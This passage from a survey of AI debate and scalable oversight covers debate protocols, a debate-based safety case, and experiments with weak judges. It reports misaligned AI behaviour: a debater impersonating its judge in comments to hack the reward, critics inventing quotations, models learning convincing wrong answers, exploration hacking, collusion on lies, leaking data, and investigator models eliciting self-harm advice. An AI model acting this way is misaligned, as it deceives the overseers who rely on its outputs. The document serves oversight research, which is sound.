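One fix, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, is to make Alice write out the whole argument. The paper calls a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays the same however large the problem is.

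For the difficult invoices, Alice would have to show how it worked out each entry. If each entry takes 1,000 steps, the full record has more than a million steps. Bob can redo them in order and show the judge the first wrong one. Alice can no longer hide the error inside an entry that nobody has worked out, because the argument now includes the working.

The judge has to get only a small, fixed number of these steps right. For a legal contract, a human rater might see only a few sentences, whether the contract is ten pages long or a thousand. The paper also extends the method to human judgments that vary randomly, with the main theorem for that case formalised in the proof-checking language Lean.

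The method assumes that the full argument can be written in steps a person can judge, and that Alice has the resources to write it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a significant sacrifice. A coding assistant, for instance, would have to explain how and why each piece of its program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. In the original game, it would only have to defend the line that Bob attacked.

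### Putting a probability on each part

The second repair, prover-estimator debate, lets Alice keep the argument short and no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the problem into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is right. Alice must then pick a part where Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose again that one of the 1,024 entries is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each half of the list a 50% chance of being right, since one of them contains the error. Once Alice has picked a half, Bob gives each of the two quarters of the list within it a 75% chance. After ten choices, a single entry is left, and Bob gives it a 1,023/1,024 chance of being right.

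The judge now checks that entry. Alice's reward is the gap between Bob's probability and the truth, counted as a gain if Alice named the right direction and a loss if not. Suppose Alice says that Bob's probability is too low. If the entry is right, Alice gains 1/1,024. If it is the wrong one, Alice loses 1,023/1,024. The average reward is

(1,023/1,024) × (1/1,024) − (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024) = 0.

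Alice knows no more than Bob about where the error is, so Alice cannot exploit it. In the earlier rounds, Alice can earn a reward only by predicting how Bob's new estimates will conflict with the previous ones, and here they never conflict. Alice can also earn a reward at the start if Bob's opening estimate supports Alice's answer, but here it doesn't.

The judge only has to judge correctly whether the claim remaining in the last round is true. The rules of the game determine all the other rewards from Bob's estimates.

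Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any Alice there is a Bob, with computing power comparable to hers, who can keep her from gaining by dishonesty. However, their proof builds this Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a good enough Bob.

This version works less well when Alice is honest. Suppose all 1,024 entries are right, and so is the total. A dishonest Bob can say that the total is wrong and give each entry a 1/1,024 chance of being the error. Whichever entry Alice picks, Bob's estimate is off by only 1/1,024, so Alice's reward for being right is tiny. Developers would need roughly a thousand debates to get a useful training signal, which is no better than having Bob search at random in the original game.

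The method works better when the conclusion does not depend on any single part. Suppose the 1,024 entries are studies of a drug, two-thirds of them (683) find that it works, and the question is whether most of the studies find this. About 171 of the 683 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a dishonest Bob who denies the conclusion has to give the favourable studies an average one-in-four chance of being wrong. If Alice knows that these studies are sound, it can pick one and show that Bob's estimate is off by about 0.25, roughly 250 times the error in the invoice example.

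Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The drug example has ρ = 4. For a claim that depends on both its halves being right, such as the invoice total, ρ is 2 at every split, so ten splits multiply the uncertainty by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

When an argument is too unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. This makes the method less useful but doesn't lead it to accept false answers. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. The paper suggests that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

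The theorem also requires Alice to know the correct answer to every part. Irving explained in a comment that without this condition, a mathematician could rewrite a problem so that it always had plenty of independent evidence and could be made stable. But the debaters might be unable to answer any of the new parts.

The guarantee applies to average results over many questions, so a judge can still pick the wrong side in a particular debate. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error.

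### A safety case built on debate

A developer who used debate would still have to argue that the resulting system was safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four claims:

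1. Training has made the agent good at debate, so that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the agent is in use, because developers keep putting its work through debates and retraining it.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with that many errors.

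The first claim could fail if a debater deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that it wants to hide from people. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and do not yet know how to rule it out. One of their ideas for detecting it in Alice is to keep Alice fixed, train Bob further, and see whether Alice's reward falls.

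The second claim needs a debate protocol that deals with obfuscated arguments, and it also needs good human input. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of every path. This process is too large to run in practice, and debate is supposed to reach the same answer by following one path. A perfect debate would therefore give the same answer as the full process even when that answer is wrong.

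That could happen even if every verdict were correct. Alice might use a word in different senses in different parts of the argument, and a judge who saw only the end of each path would find nothing wrong. Some versions of debate let one side cross-examine the other about such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not.

Judges may also make mistakes, and systematic mistakes are again worse than random ones. The debaters cannot plan to exploit an occasional misreading, but if the judge always reads a badly printed 3 as an 8, Alice can learn to steer debates towards badly printed 3s. The safety case therefore needs evidence that people make few systematic errors on the questions they judge, and that the AI model imitating them adds few of its own. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure, even though they leave out questions that involve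 value judgments.

The fourth claim is that the deployment can tolerate the errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error could be as harmful as possible and that the agent could coordinate them. If an agent took 10,000 actions and 0.1% were bad, the developer would have to show that ten coordinated bad actions could not cause a disaster. This is more plausible for an agent in an isolated datacentre than for one that runs a power grid.

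The agent's final research paper gets a stricter check, because people will act on it. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If the debates fail independently and a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each one, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three. The real chance could be higher, because a flaw that the debaters cannot find the first time may be just as hard to find the third time.

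Even with all this, Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case for an AI system's alignment this way. They see the sketch mainly as a guide to the research still missing.

### Can a debater win by manipulating the judge?

The most obvious objection to debate is that it trains AI systems to be convincing. A system much cleverer than its judge might win by exploiting the judge's emotions or biases. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) reports that AI systems are already highly persuasive. Irving and colleagues considered an extreme form of the worry, in which an AI talks a person into doing something dangerous through text alone. They credited this idea to the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

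They reply that the judge doesn't have to be immune to manipulation, because an equally capable opponent can expose it. Honesty only has to win more often than lying. Suppose a lie beats the truth in 30% of debates. If Bob is honest, Alice would win 30% of the time by lying, but about 50% of the time by giving the same honest answer as Bob, since two copies of one model should be equally good at arguing for it. Training therefore pushes Alice towards honesty, even though the judge would fall for the lie 30% of the time.

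This argument fails wherever a lie wins more than half the time, even if honesty wins on average. If lies win 60% of debates on one topic and 10% on all the others, a model can learn to lie on that one topic. The honest side therefore has to win more than half the time on every kind of question that the debaters can tell apart. This is a much weaker requirement than a judge who is never fooled, but hard to verify on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

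The judge's existing beliefs are a problem even without manipulation. If Alice opens with something false that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to better ones, or training people to judge. They also propose asking judges for their opinion after every few statements. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate, the debate was too short or the method isn't working.

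To guard against deliberate manipulation, they recommend keeping each statement short, so that an attack on the judge would take several turns and Bob could point it out. This helps only if the judge can still listen to Bob by then. Bob must also be about as capable as Alice, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Developers might notice an early attack if, say, the debater who spoke first suddenly began to win every time. They would get no such warning if the first successful attack let the system escape their control.

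Keeping the game zero-sum gives Bob a reason to expose Alice's lies. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest would require a definition of honesty for the game to use, and nobody can write one down. Without it, the debaters could agree on consistent lies and both collect the reward.

Honest debaters can still cause harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers debaters that follow the rules and answer honestly while pursuing a hidden aim. They could leak private information through the transcript, and a judge who only picks the better answer would have no reason to penalise them for this.

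Yudkowsky and Irving, by then chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, debated these methods for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. The forum user gustaf (2026) published a record of the debate, *Transcript*. Yudkowsky began by saying that superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, was probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. The two had agreed to raise a hand higher the more they disagreed, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

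Yudkowsky's opening claim is about institutions, so a better debate protocol would answer only part of it. The safety case Irving co-wrote also relies on an organisation to isolate the datacentre, keep retraining the agent and check that its judges are reliable. Irving and his co-authors are tentatively optimistic that better tools for judges and rules against claims people tend to misjudge can improve the human input.

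## Experiments with weak judges

The theorems about debate assume a judge who never makes a mistake, so they can't be used to predict how well a real judge would do. Researchers can measure this by using a judge weaker than themselves. They hide a text from the judge, or pick a judge less skilled than the debaters, and then check each verdict against the correct answer.

Julian Michael, who helped run some of the first such experiments, calls this approach sandwiching in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Sandwiching tests whether a non-expert with AI help can become as accurate as an expert. If so, an expert might be able to use the same method to oversee a system that outperforms every expert.

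In a typical test, the judge answers a question about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without having read it. Two debaters who have the story argue for different answers and quote from it, and the judge knows that the quotes are genuine. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy with guessing between two answers, which would be right half the time, and with the accuracy of a person who has read the story, which serves as the upper benchmark.

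### Consultancy as the comparison

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. They assign the adviser the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Consultancy represents the worst case of RLHF, in which one model is trained to win approval from a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

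Suppose a judge sides with the consultant 90% of the time, whatever the consultant argues. The judge is then right 90% of the time when the consultant argues for the correct answer and 10% of the time otherwise. If the two cases are equally common, that averages to 50%, no better than guessing. Michael says an AI judge in one well-known experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In a debate the judge can't believe both sides, so it can't reach a verdict just by trusting whoever is speaking.

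Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, though, because in half the cases the judge never hears anyone argue for the right answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also found that many errors by human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A judge who gets no help is a harder baseline.

### Missing a text or missing a skill

In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran the story test with debaters hired from New York University's debate team, employing half the team. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters instead. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

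Not having seen the story is an unusual disadvantage, because a judge could overcome it by reading. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw and lacked only their skill. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and science, with 128 questions each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

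When the text was hidden from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and unaided answers for every judge except the weakest. But all the judges did better when given the text than with debate. When the judge lacked skill, debate again beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over unaided answers. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and the result for Gemini 1.0 Pro was inconclusive. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than without it, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

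Debaters can quote a fact that the judge is missing, but a judge who is missing a skill still has to follow the debaters' explanation and notice where it goes wrong.

Kenton and colleagues found a clearer advantage for debate when the AI chose which answer to defend, as it would in training. In open consultancy, where the AI argued for its choice unopposed, the judge was as easily convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. When an opponent argued back, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices, though it also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Training on the consultancy verdicts would therefore reward the model for mistakes it already made.

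### People and AI models as judges

Most of these judges were AI models standing in for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They recruited 507 people and wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Around half the participants started with a mistaken general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also be wrong about US policy towards them in the 1970s.

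Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the claims, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Debate therefore corrected many false beliefs, but people who read one were still only modestly more accurate than random guessing.

Combining verdicts helped more. When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

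AI judges gave mixed results. With no belief planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger AI judges probably had most of this information already, so debate could add little. The comparison with people is tentative because people and AI models differ in much more than the information they have.

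### The critic's first message

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks more closely at judges who can see the whole problem. A model, the proposer, wrote an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and then both could reply. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic.

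They scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by always giving the same verdict. F1 combines two fractions: the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right, and the share of correct answers that the judge recognised. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for wrong answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, the average of 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

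Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge made its own check: consultancy | Judge made its own check: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
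| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. They give the share in which the judge worked something out for itself instead of summarising what the speakers wrote.

In the three successful pairings, the judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. In training, approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

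Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later replies, the judges' scores barely changed, and they gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. In the code pairing where debate had worked, giving the judge more text in favour of the answer, from a second consultant, did not help as much as adding a critic.

*When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers' post about the work, describes two cases. In one, a programming problem asked for a tree (a branching diagram) with n points and a given total for the sizes of all its branches. The proposer's program treated any total of at least n as possible. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs, found they worked, and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, for instance, the whole tree counts as a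 branch of size 3 and the two end points as branches of size 1, which makes 5. The program would accept a request for 3, which no three-point tree can meet. The judge worked out the limit, traced the example and changed its verdict.

The other case came from the gpt-oss pairing. A program gave the wrong output when its input was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a row for 0, but the row described a special case that did not exist in the program. The judge then confidently approved the program.

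Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic points out. It wasn't enough for the debater to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true in all five pairings and debate failed in two. In those two, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both missing, so the data can't show whether one alone would have been enough. A simpler prompt for the judge shrank the gain in the larger Qwen pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because consultancy improved.

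A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that the setup was a grader with extra steps, since nothing made the critic oppose the proposer. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The critic was free to side with the proposer, and nobody had trained it to win, so the results provide little evidence about how a judge copes with a critic that has learned to mislead.

### When a few checks make a judge worse

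A small experiment with invented worlds found that giving judges a way to look up facts can make them do worse. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about fictional continents three times, with one copy arguing for the wrong answer. The debaters had descriptions of these worlds. The judge did not, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a particular statement.

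A 70B judge was fooled in 1.9% of debates with no questions allowed, 8.8% with one question, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. In a smaller set of 39 debates with twenty questions allowed, it made no mistakes. An 8B judge was fooled in 18.6% of debates with no questions and 26.1% with two.

The larger judge often asked about a claim from the honest side that was true in substance but worded too strongly. For instance, it asked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the model answering the questions should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no", and the judge then treated the honest debater as unreliable. The smaller judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant from the dishonest side and then accepted that side's conclusion.

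The wrong "no" answers are a flaw in the experiment's fact-checker, but real fact-checkers also make mistakes. The second error is more instructive because the judge had to choose what to look up, and confirming a fact could settle the question only if the answer depended on it. In the invoice game described earlier, the rules lead the judge to an entry that decides the dispute, so checking that entry is enough.

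### Training a model to convince its judge

All these experiments used models that had already been trained. Training is a harder test, because the model can adapt to the judge's mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics problems, with the model itself as the judge. It wrote four answers to each problem and then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted. Zhou used the correct answers only to audit the results.

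Zhou also had the model answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The model's mistakes looked more convincing, though the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter on average than before training, with tidy working and bad arithmetic.

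In a control run, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the correct answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated. The training method was the same, so the problem came from the reward.

The paper gives a ceiling on how far the judge's approval can exceed the truth. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge then accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers. Subtracting a gives

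gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

The gap between the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy is largest when the judge accepts every answer, right or wrong. With 21% accuracy, the gap can reach 79 percentage points, and Zhou measured 73.5. When the model could reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time, so the gap could reach only 16 points, and the measured gap was 8.6. This ceiling is simple arithmetic and offers no protection, but it shows that the danger is greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which include the hard tasks for which developers most want oversight.

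Selection can have the same effect without training. On programming problems, Zhou had a judge pick the answer it rated highest from a growing pool. With one answer, the judge's approval exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With sixteen, the excess was 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model, the effect appeared in three of five runs. A developer without the hidden answers would have had trouble telling which runs had gone wrong.

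### Larger and more varied judges

Using a better judge, or several different ones, may not solve the problem. Zhou gave the trained Qwen model's answers to judges that had played no part in the training, and all of them accepted more of the wrong answers than they had before the model was trained. A 14B model from the same family accepted 77% of them, up from 57%. Google's Gemma accepted 92%, up from 76%, and Meta's Llama accepted 57%, up from 48%.

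Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 47%. When Zhou used this unanimous panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that had taken no part in the training was also fooled more often.

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. An answer plausible enough for every judge to accept will pass under any voting rule. A stricter rule, such as unanimity, raises the standard of plausibility, and training then produces answers that meet it. This explanation depends on the judges having a similar sense of what is plausible, which the measured overlap in their errors supports.

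### Making the judge answer first

The judge rejected almost all wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. It accepted 1.2% of them, even with the model's answer in view, compared with 71.9% when it was instead told to recompute the problem and reject doubtful answers.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 71.9%, so it cannot have been solving the problems independently, despite its instructions to do so.

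The remedy also worked during training. Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the model from learning to deceive, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048.

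The more serious limitation is that the judge must be able to do the task. On the programming problems, committing first reduced an 8B judge's excess approval from 38 points to 23. It slightly increased a 1.7B judge's excess approval, from 59 to 64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, which rules out essays and research plans.

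In Zhou's experiment, the model being trained was weaker than the judge. It answered without reasoning and was right about a fifth of the time, while the judge could solve 93% of the problems. Scalable oversight is meant for the opposite situation, in which the judge is weaker than the model. A judge that has to solve every problem also loses the advantage that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

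### Training with a critic

Debate is supposed to help when the judge can't solve the task. An early training experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used the hidden-story test and raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a stronger model on competition-style mathematics, where it had room to improve. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge in place of human feedback.)

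The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems by itself and did not change during training. In the ordinary version, a more capable Gemini model playing the role of Alice wrote a solution, and the judge voted on it eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, so six votes earned 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and received the rest of the reward, which would be 0.25 in this example.

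Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with training directly on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than its height, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

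The researchers had to limit Bob to between 50 and 150 words to get this result. Without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. One drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

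Bob also ignored its instructions. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it for making Alice lose, and by the end it rarely conceded. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the true verdict. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but the judge was hard to persuade, and Bob improved only slowly.

Replies made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges, but they mattered here when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Debates then gave better results when Alice could answer Bob than when she couldn't. Her answer made no difference with the normal judge.

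Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that the value of replies also depends on the task. It approximated training by sampling many solutions and criticisms from already trained models and selecting those that did best with a judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. Replies improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Selecting stronger criticisms made no measurable difference, though the experiment had only 28 questions and could have missed a small one.

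### Believing the critic or checking it

A critic could improve a judge's verdicts in two ways. The judge might trust the critic, who is right more often, or the critic might show the judge something it can check for itself. The difference matters because a judge that relies on trust alone will also accept a bad critic's claims.

In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the judges' overall scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, which could happen whether the judges did their own checking or copied the critic. The transcripts suggest they checked, because the successful judges nearly always worked something out for themselves. But written checks can be misleading, as the table with the imaginary special case was.

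A better test of whether a judge checks the critic's claims or just trusts them is to have the critic lie, because a judge who checks should reject an invented error. The weakened judge in the debate training failed this test. Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the problem, and these lies easily swayed the judge. With its reasoning switched on, the same judge worked carefully through the solution and the criticism, and Bob's quibbles about the wording of a problem occasionally won some votes but rarely a majority. The same model can therefore trust the critic or check its claims, depending on how much it is allowed to think.

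Trust doesn't explain everything, however. Even when the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, and he succeeded, Alice's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob. Rivalry alone may provide some benefit. Suppose the judge would give 0.9 to both a correct solution and a polished wrong one, so training wouldn't favor either. If Bob's bluffs lower both scores by 0.3, and a real error lowers the wrong solution's score by another 0.2, the rewards become 0.6 and 0.4. The judge is now too harsh, but the correct solution gets the higher reward. This would stop working if Bob found bluffs that worked better against correct solutions than against wrong ones.

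Overall, the evidence suggests that reliable gains come mainly from the judge's ability to check claims. Debate helped most when the judge could confirm a quotation or trace a counterexample. It helped much less for Carro and colleagues' participants, who had to weigh two accounts without a text to check them against. Zhou's result also supports this explanation, since the judge became reliable once it had its own answer for comparison.

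### What a weak judge cannot stand in for

Researchers can score a judge's verdicts only on tasks where a person or program can already determine the right answer. These experiments therefore can't measure how often a judge would miss errors that nobody can recognise.

The gaps in ability are also small. Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, its immediate successor, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a larger model from its own family. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that people overseeing a far more capable system could face different kinds of failure. They also argue that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the small gap realistic. That argument depends on every generation being a good enough judge, because errors that one generation passes on could affect the next.

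Researchers also can't safely extrapolate the results to a larger gap in ability. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. Failures are easier to extrapolate than successes, because a much stronger model can probably fool any judge that a slightly stronger one can, and may also fool judges that the slightly stronger one can't.

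The dishonest debaters were probably weaker opponents than a system that tried hard to mislead judges. Most were finished models that developers had already trained to be honest, and researchers told them to defend a wrong answer. Human judges only read or joined arguments with such models, and no experiment here trained a debater against people over many thousands of attempts. Short programming and mathematics problems also tend to have errors that a critic can point to, so they hardly test obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find.

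Better tests are hard to build because a useful task must be difficult for the models and still have reliable answers. Another version of *When does debate help a weak judge* reports dropping three sets of problems because too many of the answer labels were wrong. On four other sets, the models already did about as well as the labels were accurate enough to measure.

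## Tasks whose answers can be checked by a test

Some questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the two prime factors of 8,633. Steinhardt thinks most questions in AI oversight are like this, and proposes training oversight assistants on huge numbers of them, using automatic tests instead of people to check the answers.

Steinhardt calls a task self-verifiable if its answer is hard to find but comparatively easy to check. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding, which Steinhardt says has driven the rapid progress in both. An oversight assistant trained on self-verifiable tasks would only need to outperform people at oversight, so developers could have one before AI outperforms people in general. Organisations without the most capable models could also build one, which would let people with no stake in the result oversee AI.

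### Searching for harmful behaviour

Behaviour elicitation means finding inputs that make a model behave in a particular way. For example, a developer may want to know whether any ordinary question leads a chatbot to give dangerous advice. Finding such a question could take millions of attempts, but a person can usually recognise the dangerous advice in a minute.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained investigator models to search for prompts that elicit a given behaviour from another model, called the subject model. An investigator receives a description of the behaviour and writes a prompt, and the subject model replies. The investigator's reward is higher the more clearly the reply shows the behaviour.

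It is easy to record a model's reply to a prompt, but hard to find a prompt that would produce a given reply. The researchers therefore first collected replies to a large set of existing prompts and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. They then had it write several prompts for each behaviour and trained it to prefer the ones that worked best.

If the behaviour is an exact sentence, no judge is needed, because a program can calculate how likely the subject model is to write it. But some investigators learned to ask the subject model to repeat the sentence, which earned a high reward and revealed almost nothing. Li and colleagues then trained more investigators with a penalty for prompts like those of earlier investigators, so each had to find a new approach.

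Developers rarely care about one exact sentence, so the researchers also used rubrics and had a judge model decide whether a reply met them. They built 3,600 rubrics from common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. The investigators got the subject model to support 85% of the misconceptions, taking the best of 25 prompts for each. They also succeeded on 81% of 3,804 rubrics based on descriptions of disordered behaviour in a psychiatric manual. Investigators that had only learned to work backwards from replies managed 82% and 76%, so training on the judge's scores added three to five percentage points.

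Llama 3.1 8B was both the judge and the subject model. Judging misconceptions was fairly easy, because people had already established that each claim was false and the judge only had to decide whether the reply supported it. Even so, one of the published successes is doubtful. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, an investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the subject model played along and described an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. A reader could reasonably call this fiction, but the investigator had no incentive to avoid it as long as the judge counted the reply as a success.

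### Rare behaviours

An investigator that almost never succeeds learns little. For example, if each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain kind of dangerous advice, an investigator that tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it even once. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how Transluce deals with this by having a separate model propose replies, which yield a lower bound on how strongly the subject model tends towards the behaviour.

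In simplified form, the separate model writes an example of the dangerous advice, and a program calculates how likely the subject model is to give exactly that reply. If the probability is one in a million, the subject model must give dangerous advice at least that often. A new prompt that raises the probability to one in 100,000 earns a higher reward, even though the subject model has never given the advice. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, reports that investigators trained this way on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

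Such a discovery proves that the behaviour can happen but, as Schwettmann points out, it doesn't show how often real users would be in that situation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of a severe behaviour when prompts come from a specified distribution. The estimates closely matched those from direct sampling where both were possible, but the paper doesn't claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. Someone also has to choose a distribution of prompts that resembles real use.

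A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a better investigator might have succeeded. Elicitation is therefore self-verifiable only when it succeeds.

### Describing what a neuron responds to

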